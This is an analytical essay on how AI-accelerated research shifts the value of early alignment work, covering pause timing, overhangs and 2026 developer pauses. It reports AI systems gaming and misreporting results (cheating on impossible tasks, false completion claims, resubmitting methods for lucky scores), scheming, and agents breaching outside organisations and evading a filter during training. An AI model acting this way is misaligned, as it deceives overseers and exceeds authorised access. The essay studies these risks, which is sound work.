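The example so far assumes that 12 months pass between the arrival of AI researchers and the deadline. But those systems could also do capabilities research, which would bring the deadline closer. If they make capabilities advance three times as fast, the AI phase lasts four months instead of 12. With the speed-up of 2.7, the field now completes 11 units in that phase and 35 in total, and losing the early month reduces that total by 2.9%.

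| Share of each task at human pace | Speed-up | Cost of an early month, 12-month AI phase | Cost of an early month, 4-month AI phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 5.3 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| All | 1 | 2.8% | 3.6% |

In the 30% row, AI help in the four-month phase leaves the field slightly worse off than if AI had never learned to do research. People working alone would have completed 12 units in the original 12 months, and with AI they complete 11 in four. More generally, if AI makes alignment research s times as fast and capabilities research c times as fast, the last phase produces 12 × s/c units. Early months become less valuable only if s is larger than c. A developer who expects AI to make up for lost time therefore needs to show that AI will speed up alignment research more than capabilities research.

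Nobody knows how long the AI phase will be. Cotra mentions windows of 12 months, two years and six years. She thinks the plan needs at least six months to a year in which AI systems are very useful for safety research but not yet uncontrollable. If a system goes from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, people probably won't notice in time to use it. Even 12 months seems too short to her for getting everything in order.

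Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told the interviewer Tom Reed in June 2026 that he expected superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, in roughly two to three years, though he said it could take 10 to 20. If his main forecast is right, the 24-month human phase in the example may be too long. With only 12 months at human pace and a four-month AI phase, the field would complete 23 units in the 30% case, and losing an early month would reduce that total by 4.4%.

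### Work that must be ready beforehand

A month of human work is worth more than one unit if the AI phase depends on it. Suppose people need the full 24 months to develop ways of checking AI research, and nobody can rely on such research until they finish. If the AI researchers and the deadline both arrive a month early, the checking methods still won't be ready until month 24, so the field will have 11 months of reliable AI help instead of 12.

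In the tenfold case, this loses 10 units, or 6.9% of all the work, ten times the earlier estimate. With a 2.7-fold speed-up, the loss is 4.8%, or 7.8% if the AI phase lasts only four months. The acceleration has in effect removed a month from the most productive phase, even though the missing work was early work. However, if the checking methods would have been ready by month 20, the field has time to spare and the loss falls to one unit. AI systems might also speed up the development of checking methods, but somebody would then have to check that work without those methods.

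Methods for getting reliable work from AI systems on questions that people judge badly still need a lot of development. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, examines two. Developers could train AI systems on similar questions that people judge well and hope that the skill carries over, but they can't tell whether it has without a way to judge the harder questions. They could also use scalable oversight, which breaks a hard question into easier parts, for instance by having two AI systems debate it until they reach a single point that a person can settle. Some of the parts will still require difficult judgements, and existing methods don't cover how to combine the answers when the evidence for them overlaps. Bowkis and colleagues see minimal progress so far despite considerable effort.

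Cotra advises people working now to concentrate on whatever AI systems will be worst at during the AI phase. One of her examples is physical infrastructure, such as stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment against engineered diseases. Another is social consensus, because she thinks an idea such as a treaty to slow AI down needs years to become familiar enough for governments to consider it in a crisis. Large companies also find it hard to change direction suddenly, so she would like them to gradually raise the share of AI labour they devote to safety, well before the AI phase.

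Researchers outside the companies have a further reason to value early months. During the AI phase, a company might keep its best systems to itself, or charge a lot for them because it could use the same chips to build something better. Cotra expects outsiders will probably be able to buy AI labour at first, but is very unsure about later. She suggests foundations could protect themselves against rising prices by owning chips or shares in chipmakers. A nonprofit that can't get AI researchers at all would do 12 units of work in the last 12 months, instead of 120. One early month would then be 2.8% of its total work, compared with 0.7% for a company that has AI researchers.

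### Automated researchers with a score to raise

AI systems can already speed up some alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, provides the clearest evidence. The researchers gave AI agents ten known faults to fix in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying disguised harmful requests.

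For each fault, four agents surveyed the published research. Five more, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, testing them and posting the results on a shared forum. Each test allowed about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and they never saw the questions in the benchmarks they were trying to improve on.

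There were three to five benchmarks for each fault. A method's score on each one was the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

(new result − original result) / (perfect result − original result)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

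For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The methods chosen for wider testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, they also reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended audits, which use conversations designed to provoke it.

The comparison with people is less conclusive. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, averaging 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for the same benchmarks. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150, so some luck is likely. The difference in cost is easier to interpret, since an agent cost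 about $4 an hour in model use and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea with 30 in which they chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well. But the agents in both groups had read the same published research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach people published in 2023. The researchers tried leaving out the literature survey only once, and the agents then closed 21% of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29%.

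People had also written the benchmarks. Agents that optimised for only one benchmark found methods that didn't generalise, so having several good ones mattered. The example with 144 units leaves out these ways in which early human research makes the AI phase more productive. A month spent building a new benchmark for a dangerous fault could be worth much more than one unit if thousands of AI researchers later use it.

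Chen and colleagues also tested a setup closer to what developers have in mind, in which one model helps align a more capable successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% in an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet had been working to raise that same audit score, and the audit covered only those ten faults, so the result doesn't show that 60 hours of AI labour can replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment training.

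### Open-ended questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, on questions with no score to raise, and reported much worse results. The questions were the central ones from two papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not made public. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, further credit for chips and full web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any other submission.

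The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both reviews were clear rejections. One paper scored two out of six overall and the other scored one. The agents proposed research directions much like those the original authors took. They then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings.

More time wouldn't obviously have helped the agents, since they didn't use what they had. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, almost all the same problems appeared.

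Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written what they were reading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were too low for a modest bias to explain. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use more papers and newer models, and the newer models might do better.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the different results probably have more to do with the tasks than with the model. The agents fixing known faults probably benefited most from having a score, though they also had other advantages, such as a literature survey and colleagues to learn from. An agent with a score can try 150 methods and keep the best without knowing in advance which will work. In open-ended research, it has to decide for itself whether an idea is promising, whether an experiment is good enough and when to start again.

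Carlsmith recommends automating empirical alignment research first, which fits these results as long as the experiments have clear measures of success. If half of alignment research is like fixing known faults and goes ten times as fast, while the other half is open-ended and stays at human pace, research overall goes 1.8 times as fast. With a 12-month AI phase, losing an early month then removes 2.2% of total alignment research, which is closer to the loss with no AI help than to the 0.7% loss in the tenfold case.

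### Research that Claude leads

Anthropic has tried to measure how much AI contributes to its everyday research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. On the scale Anthropic used, which comes from Epoch AI, "leads" means that AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at this level or the one below, where AI may do large portions of a task under close human direction. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

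The rise is steep, but it is hard to convert into a speed-up. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else went at the old pace, research would be only 35% faster. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time. Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, including Slack messages. The 26% is for AI research in general, with no separate figure for alignment. The index supports the tenfold case only by showing that AI is quickly taking on larger tasks.

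### Mistakes that nobody notices

Whether AI research labour makes early months less valuable depends on how much it speeds up alignment compared with capabilities. The two kinds of research also differ in what happens after a mistake. Irving pointed out to Reed that developers can tell when a capabilities experiment has gone badly, because the model is weak, and can run another. They may not get a second attempt if alignment fails badly enough.

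Suppose AI researchers develop 100 new methods, of which 20 don't work. If these are capabilities methods, benchmarks might catch 19 of the 20, leaving 81 methods with one dud among them. If they are alignment methods, the checks might catch only 10, leaving 90 methods with 10 duds. When a developer picks five methods to rely on, the chance that all five work is about 94% for capabilities methods and 55% for alignment methods. If the AI researchers worked ten times as fast, the developer would have 900 alignment methods to choose from, 100 of them duds, but the chance that all five work would still be about 55%.

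Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect more errors of this kind from AI systems doing research than from human researchers, even if the systems aren't trying to sabotage anything. Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss. AI systems also make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. AI systems also produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.

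AI systems already misreport their results. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. In the study of known faults, Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 affected the main results, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

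Collecting more evidence helps a developer less if the same AI model produces all of it. Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of its own. Ten papers then report results that are each twice as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that it is scheming falls to 0.1%. But they may all depend on one theory of how AI systems behave. If there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and the papers are worthless as evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%.

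Irving has seen good behaviour fail to carry over from one kind of task to another. Around 2022, he worked on Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it would readily write racist poems. The team could see this problem immediately because racist poems are easy to recognise. It may be much harder to recognise failures that appear only when a system becomes more capable than its supervisors, and Irving notes that developers have no evidence from systems at that level.

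### Where alignment might keep up

Some alignment research has feedback as good as any in capabilities research. The ten known faults are one example, and Irving thinks mathematical theory may be another, because AI systems can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. He has a stake in this being true, since Resolution, the nonprofit he co-founded, intends to combine human theorists with extensive automation. Automated proof would be especially valuable if alignment needs the long chains of theory that Soares described. But a valid proof about AI systems is useful only if its assumptions hold for real ones, and people would still have to judge whether they do.

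Cotra told 80,000 Hours that much of safety research is very similar to other machine learning research, and that her friends who were getting big speed-ups from AI were safety researchers. She expects AI to help less with subjects further from software, such as moral philosophy or policy. In her worst case, AI systems become brilliant at improving AI research but remain poor at everything else, including safety. The months before the deadline would then pass quickly, and alignment researchers would get no extra help from AI.

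Even for problems with good benchmarks, feedback may become slower as AI systems improve. An agent can run 100 half-hour experiments in a row in about two days. But some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days at a time. If each experiment takes three days, 100 in a row would take 300 days, however many chips the agent has. Chen and colleagues expect this to make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

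The speed of alignment research also depends on how much AI labour it receives. Cotra thinks that if the companies' plan fails, the most likely reason is that they won't move enough of this labour from capabilities to safety, because they will be afraid of falling behind. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 to safety. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research even if both used equally good AI systems.

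Anthropic's current safety share is higher than the one in Cotra's example. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%, or 120 times Cotra's figure. This suggests that Anthropic's AI labour is directed more towards safety than its research as a whole. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capabilities work if it helped safety and capabilities equally. However, the figures cover one week at one company, before AI could do most of the research and before competition had become as intense as Cotra fears.

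## Trading early months for later ones

A developer can accept that speeding up AI takes months away from alignment research and still defend it if it also adds months later, when researchers have more capable systems to study. This could happen if the developer uses up an overhang, meaning unused potential such as spare computing power, leaving less room for a sudden jump in capabilities. It could also happen if the developer gets ahead of its rivals and then uses its lead to pause.

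Whether the exchange pays depends on how much more researchers achieve in a late month. If an action removes e early months and adds l late ones, the field completes more work as long as

l × late rate > e × early rate

Suppose that without acceleration, researchers would have 16 quiet months, then two hectic ones in which capabilities jump from harmless to dangerous. With acceleration, they have eight quiet months and four with nearly dangerous systems, so the deadline comes after 12 months instead of 18. The field loses eight early months and gains two late ones, which is a net gain if it achieves more than four times as much in a late month as in an early one. If it makes 10 units of progress in an early month and 100 in a late one, the total rises from 360 to 480. If it makes only 20 in a late month, the total falls from 200 to 160. In both cases, research that has to be done in sequence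 loses six months.

### Using up an overhang

Christiano used the overhang argument to defend his work on RLHF. He thought that if researchers had avoided the method, people would have kept underestimating what AI systems could do. Progress would have been slower for a while, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. He argued similarly that if people succeed in slowing the growth of spending on training runs, that growth will be faster later and start from a lower level. He would much rather the first AI systems that transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion.

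Suppose, for example, that nobody can raise more than $100 billion for one training run. If the first dangerous system costs $1 billion, its developer could spend a hundred times as much on later ones, and might do so within a few years. If it costs $10 billion, the developer could increase spending only tenfold. In that case, capabilities should rise more slowly during the period when Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen.

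He thought these effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing AI down by avoiding RLHF. So on his account, the overhang argument reduces the loss from acceleration but doesn't eliminate it.

The argument also holds only if the overhang stays used up. One critic guessed that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, did as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. If investment like that keeps raising the pace, the late months will be as hectic as before. Christiano answered that ChatGPT had such an effect only because people's understanding of what language models could do had fallen so far behind. He expected that gap to close anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, which came out less than four months after ChatGPT.

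His answer is fairly convincing for public ignorance, since the same abilities can surprise people only once. It is less convincing for computing power, because a developer that uses all of today's chips doesn't stop manufacturers from making better ones next year, and its orders help pay for them.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives other reasons to avoid a hardware overhang. When chips are cheap, more organisations can afford to build a dangerous system, including some that can't afford a safety team. More developers also make competition worse and agreements harder to reach, and give inspectors more sites to check. Large developers could prevent this by spending enough to stay at the limit of what the hardware allows, but McAleese warns that the lost alignment time could easily outweigh the benefit. Slower hardware progress would shrink the overhang without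 reducing the time for alignment research, although chipmakers have strong reasons to resist it.

### Spending a lead on a pause

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes how a leading developer could "burn" its lead by taking extra precautions while its rivals catch up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and can't easily become permanent, since it ends when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is strong by then, the competitor might agree to stop too. But the pause can't be much longer than the lead, and Bostrom saw no clear leader and estimated that whichever developer was ahead led by only a few months.

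How much the rest of the field gains depends on whether rivals copy the leader's methods and on who is allowed to study the finished system. Suppose a developer's rivals would reach dangerous capabilities in 36 months. The developer speeds up and gets there in 30, but its methods spread and the rivals now get there in 33. The developer pauses for the three months before they catch up. The field has lost three months of research, or 150 researcher-years at 50 researcher-years a month. In return, some researchers get three months to study a system that would otherwise have been put into use immediately.

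If only the developer's own staff can study it, and they do a tenth of the field's work, they would normally complete 15 researcher-years in that time, so they would have to be 11 times as productive as usual to make up the loss. If the developer gave the whole field access, researchers would need to be only twice as productive. If its methods hadn't spread at all, the rivals would still arrive in month 36, so the developer could pause for six months with no loss of calendar time.

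The plan can also be self-defeating. If two developers each speed up by six months to gain a lead over the other, neither gets one, and the deadline arrives six months early.

In a dialogue with a capabilities researcher, Soares objects to the plan of gaining time late, saying that little time will remain by then and that adding researchers can't replace it. This objection is strong for serial work, such as his 25-year chunks of theory, but much weaker for work that has to wait for a capable system. Someone who wants to know whether a particular model deceives its overseers can't start until that model exists, so the three-month pause in the example is a pure gain for her.

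### When to launch

Bostrom has also worked out how long it would be worth waiting before launching superintelligence. In his simplest model, he weighs the danger of launching too early against the number of people who would die of other causes during the wait.

Let p₀ be the probability that a launch today would kill everyone. Safety research lowers this risk by a constant fraction g each year, so after t years it is

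P(t) = p₀ × e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g)

People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which gives a yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes that medicine reduces everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. The new rate, m₁, is 1/1,400, so people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch happens in year t, a person's expected remaining life is

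E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t))/m₁

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years she gains if it does. Her expected life is longest if the launch takes place when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

In the model, it is best to launch at once if the risk is already below this level, and to wait only while another year of safety research saves more expected life than is lost to deaths during that year. The table applies the model to an initial risk of 50%.

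| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |
| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is very fast, the risk soon falls so low that waiting longer gains little. When it is very slow, a year of waiting hardly makes the launch any safer, while about 2.5% of the population dies. Intermediate rates of progress favour the longest waits.

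Whether progress is too slow to justify waiting depends on the initial risk. If that risk is 80%, progress of 1% a year justifies a wait of 14.3 years, but progress of 0.1% a year doesn't.

High risks can be worth taking in this model because the potential gain is so large. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, people would gain life expectancy on average as long as the chance of extinction was below about 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about the 40 years they already expect. Bostrom then discounts distant years and assumes that each extra year of life matters a little less than the one before, both of which favor more caution. In the version with both changes, which also assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good, the best wait in the 10% row is 8.4 years.

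### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the simple model, safety research lowers the risk by the same percentage each year. Bostrom's multiphase model drops this assumption. Before the advanced system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions, look for failures and use it to speed up their work. He expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by diminishing returns as they solve the easier problems.

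| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Fall in one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | 0 to 20 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% |
| First months with the system | 0.3 years | 70% | 9.5% |
| Following year | 1 year | 25% | 2.4% |
| Next five years | 5 years | 5% or 10% | 0.4% or 0.9% |
| Afterwards | No limit | 2% | 0.2% |

The last column converts Bostrom's yearly rates to monthly ones. A month just after the system arrives does as much for safety as 11 earlier months if the earlier rate is 10% a year, or 23 if it is 5%. This assumption that safety work progresses faster once the system exists is the basis for his slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to pause before putting it into full use.

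The recommended pauses are usually short. For a system that is five years away, with risk falling by 10% a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is 3.6 months if a launch today would carry a 20% risk. The best pause is 1.3 years if that initial risk is 50%, and 3 years if it is 80%.

Many of the recommended pauses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* are exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years because that is when Bostrom assumed progress would slow down. If the initial burst of progress lasted a year instead of 3.6 months, the recommended pause would often be longer. The lengths and rates are illustrative guesses, so the exact durations matter little. The idea that a short pause on arrival is worth more than the same amount of time earlier depends only on the burst happening.

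#### What the trade requires

Suppose the launch will happen in five years whatever anyone does, and the initial risk is 20%. If the system arrives just before the launch, five years of research that cuts the risk by 10% a year will have reduced it to 11.8%. If a developer has the system 3.6 months sooner and pauses until the launch date, the risk is 8.5%. If the developer instead launches immediately, the risk is 12.2%.

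On these numbers, the developer reduces the risk by accelerating if it is more than about 10% likely to take the pause. For short accelerations, the general rule is

required chance of pausing = early rate of risk reduction / late rate of risk reduction

If researchers reduce the risk only twice as fast once they have the system, the developer must be at least 50% likely to pause. If they are no faster than before, the trade can't reduce the risk at all. The rule also applies only to pauses that would not have happened otherwise. A developer that would have paused for 3.6 months anyway gains no safety by building the system early, because it has only lost 3.6 months of earlier research.

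Bostrom's own case for moving quickly rests on the deaths from other causes that would occur during a delay. When he lets the decision-maker shorten the time before the system arrives, the best plan in the example is to launch 1.3 years from now, instead of after the full five years and a 3.6-month pause. Launching earlier raises the risk of extinction at launch from 8.2% to 10.5%, but it is still the best plan in the model because about a tenth of the people alive today would die of other causes in the four years saved.

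Someone who cares only about preventing an AI catastrophe can accept Bostrom's account of the late burst and still reject his advice to hurry. His model supports the pause more strongly than the acceleration. If medicine has already cut the death rate to 1/1,400 by the time the system arrives, the best pause in his 50% case rises from 1.3 years to 6.1.

#### Tests during the pause

A developer can adjust the length of its pause as test results come in. In another version of the model, the developer starts with no idea whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and runs a new test each time research has lowered the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails the test 30% of the time. The developer launches sooner after a series of passes and waits longer after failures.

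If the system is five years away and progress is 10% a year until then, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause and the average risk rises slightly. Bostrom adds that tests have value only if the people in charge will let the results change their decision.

All these versions assume that the system itself poses a danger only once it is launched. If it could escape or sabotage the research while people were studying it, the late months would also be risky, and there would be less reason to arrive early to get more of them.

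### Who counts

Bostrom's calculation takes a person-affecting view, which counts only people who are already alive. An impersonal view would also count everyone who might live in the future. If extinction would prevent billions of future lives, waiting a few more years to reduce the risk looks much better than it does in his model. He leaves the impersonal analysis for later work and says that his results don't support any particular policy.

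The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Full speed ahead!* that this disclaimer is inadequate. Bostrom is well known for arguing that future generations matter enormously, and Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish the half of the analysis that excludes them first. He also doubts that the model reflects what living people want. He expects that an ordinary person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Many people also care about what happens after they die. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a risk, and he points out that Bostrom never mentions consent.

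Commenters on a forum copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised further objections. One argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, which would probably have ended in extinction long ago. Another noted that the model leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI.

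Bostrom replied that he doesn't hold the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible position. This is a reasonable defence of studying the question, but a developer who cites the model to justify moving faster would still need to show that the conclusion holds when the other parts are included.

McAleese's 2022 model is closer to the impersonal view. McAleese estimates a 50% chance that superintelligence built that year would cause an existential catastrophe, and assumes that each year of alignment research lowers this chance by about one percentage point. Waiting also adds some risk, because an aligned superintelligence could protect humanity from other catastrophes. Using estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese puts the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and similar dangers at only about 0.003 percentage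 points a year, so under these assumptions a year's delay removes roughly 300 times as much risk as it adds.

Future technologies are a bigger worry. On Ord's figures, engineered pandemics and other new inventions add about 8% to the risk over the century, nearly as much as his 10% for AI. McAleese concludes that an earlier superintelligence might reduce total risk if these dangers are larger than the danger from AI. But spread evenly over the century, 8% is about 0.08 points a year, far less than the one point that McAleese assumes a year of alignment research removes. Hurrying would reduce total risk only if those dangers were concentrated in the next few years, or if alignment research were much less productive than that.

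| | Bostrom's simple model | McAleese's model |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it counts | People alive today | Humanity's whole future |
| Yearly cost of waiting | About 2.5% of people die | About 0.003 to 0.08 points of extra existential risk |
| Effect of a year's safety research | Risk falls by a fixed percentage | Risk falls by one percentage point |

The two models disagree about speed mainly because they measure the losses from waiting so differently, but they also disagree about trading early months for later ones. McAleese expects alignment research to be slowed by diminishing returns and sped up by a larger field and more relevant AI systems, and guesses that these effects roughly cancel out. If so, every month removes the same amount of risk, about 0.08 points, and giving up six early months for three late ones is a net loss of three months. The estimate of one point a year is very uncertain,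 as McAleese acknowledges, and so is the assumption that risk falls at a constant rate.

### The pauses of 2026

The trade depends on developers stopping when the time comes. In 2026 they stopped some of their work, though usually for much less time than is optimal in Bostrom's model.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, reports that the company paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had also breached three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several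 weeks.

On the generous assumption that alignment research went as fast during OpenAI's two weeks as in Bostrom's burst, it would have reduced a 20% risk to about 19%. These pauses were also responses to security failures. Spending two weeks repairing defences may be necessary, but it doesn't replace two weeks of alignment research lost to an earlier acceleration. It also matters that Bostrom places the danger at launch, because the harm from the break-in occurred during testing.

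OpenAI stopped more of its work in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an agent in training evaded a filter on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. The company said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, reported that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* then reported that the company had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

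This is closer to what Bostrom recommends, because the length of the pause depended on evidence about safety rather than on a date. But a pause that covers evaluation and the use of tools also stops some of the experiments that are supposed to make late months valuable. To get the full benefit, a developer would have to stop making its systems more capable while letting alignment researchers keep running them, with enough security to do so safely.

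Competition limits how much one company can slow down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That is consistent with the plan to gain a lead and then use it, but it also means that accelerating without gaining a large lead would not lead to a pause.

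In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "an extra year or two". His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match that. Evaluators could help show whether a pause was justified or whether a company was keeping to one, but they don't by themselves add any months for alignment research.

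The value of Amodei's extra year would depend heavily on when it came. At the rates in Bostrom's multiphase model, a year before the dangerous system exists lowers the risk by 5% or 10%, while a year that begins when it arrives lowers it by 43%. But companies may be least willing to stop when the system is finished and a rival is close behind, so waiting until then to pause is risky. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level at that point, both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Neither side would then need a lead in order to pause, so neither would have had to accelerate to get one.

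## Weighing lost time against safety gains

To check a developer's claim that its safety research outweighs the time lost by accelerating AI capabilities, we first need to know how much time was lost. Few people have tried to estimate this, and the clearest attempts come from an argument about RLHF in early 2023.

### Days and weeks

Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he had made progress a few tenths of a percent faster in those years, though he called this a wild guess, and had perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The number of days is also a guess, but it is consistent with the percentage, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

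Christiano's critic was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka compared ChatGPT's effect to $10 billion of extra investment. He guessed that the world would invest between $200 billion and $500 billion in AI in 2023, so ChatGPT's share was 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that share. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring powerful AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week closer if it lasted only one year. Taking everything into account, he put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks.

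Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought powerful AI 8 to 16 weeks closer. He thought each dollar ChatGPT attracted would do three to five times as much to bring powerful AI closer as the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it would go directly towards that goal. He also saw a small chance that the race between Google and Microsoft had made a much bigger difference. Multiplying Christiano's range of 1 to 4 weeks by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, so this factor alone could explain most of the disagreement. Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about it.

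The λ formula gives a rough check. If investment works like adding researchers and λ is between 0.2 and 0.6, then 2% to 5% more investment makes a year's research 0.4% to 3% faster, which saves between one and eleven days. That fits Christiano's figure for a single year. Saving eight weeks would require the extra investment to continue for years or be much better targeted than most investment. Both may have happened, but we can't observe how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT. Any such estimate also needs a correction for what rivals would have done anyway, and Christiano considered that correction very large.

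*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* warns that many small shifts in the deadline add up. If each of the 100 people on Christiano's imagined list brought the deadline four days closer, together they would bring it more than a year closer, though each could truthfully call their own effect small.

The same reply argues that a small early gain has large later effects because capabilities grow exponentially. The absolute size of the gain does grow, but the amount of time by which it brings later capabilities forward stays the same. If capabilities double every year, a 3% gain makes every later level arrive about two weeks sooner, whether the gain comes now or in five years. The shift grows only if the gain also speeds up later progress, for example by attracting investment that pays for further gains.

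### The multiplier

Bringing powerful AI forward by a few days can still take a lot of time away from alignment research, because every researcher loses those days. In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez applied the same reasoning to delay. If someone delays powerful AI by a year, the whole field gains a year. They thought the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one, so a median researcher who delays AI mostly gives that time to people who will use it better.

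They had in mind work such as testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour, which could give a company a reason to wait, and helping rival companies trust one another. They roughly estimated that an hour of this work gains between 1.5 and 5 hours of alignment research, adjusted for quality, but they were already revising this figure when they published it. They wanted about half of alignment researchers to do such work, compared with about a fifth at the time.

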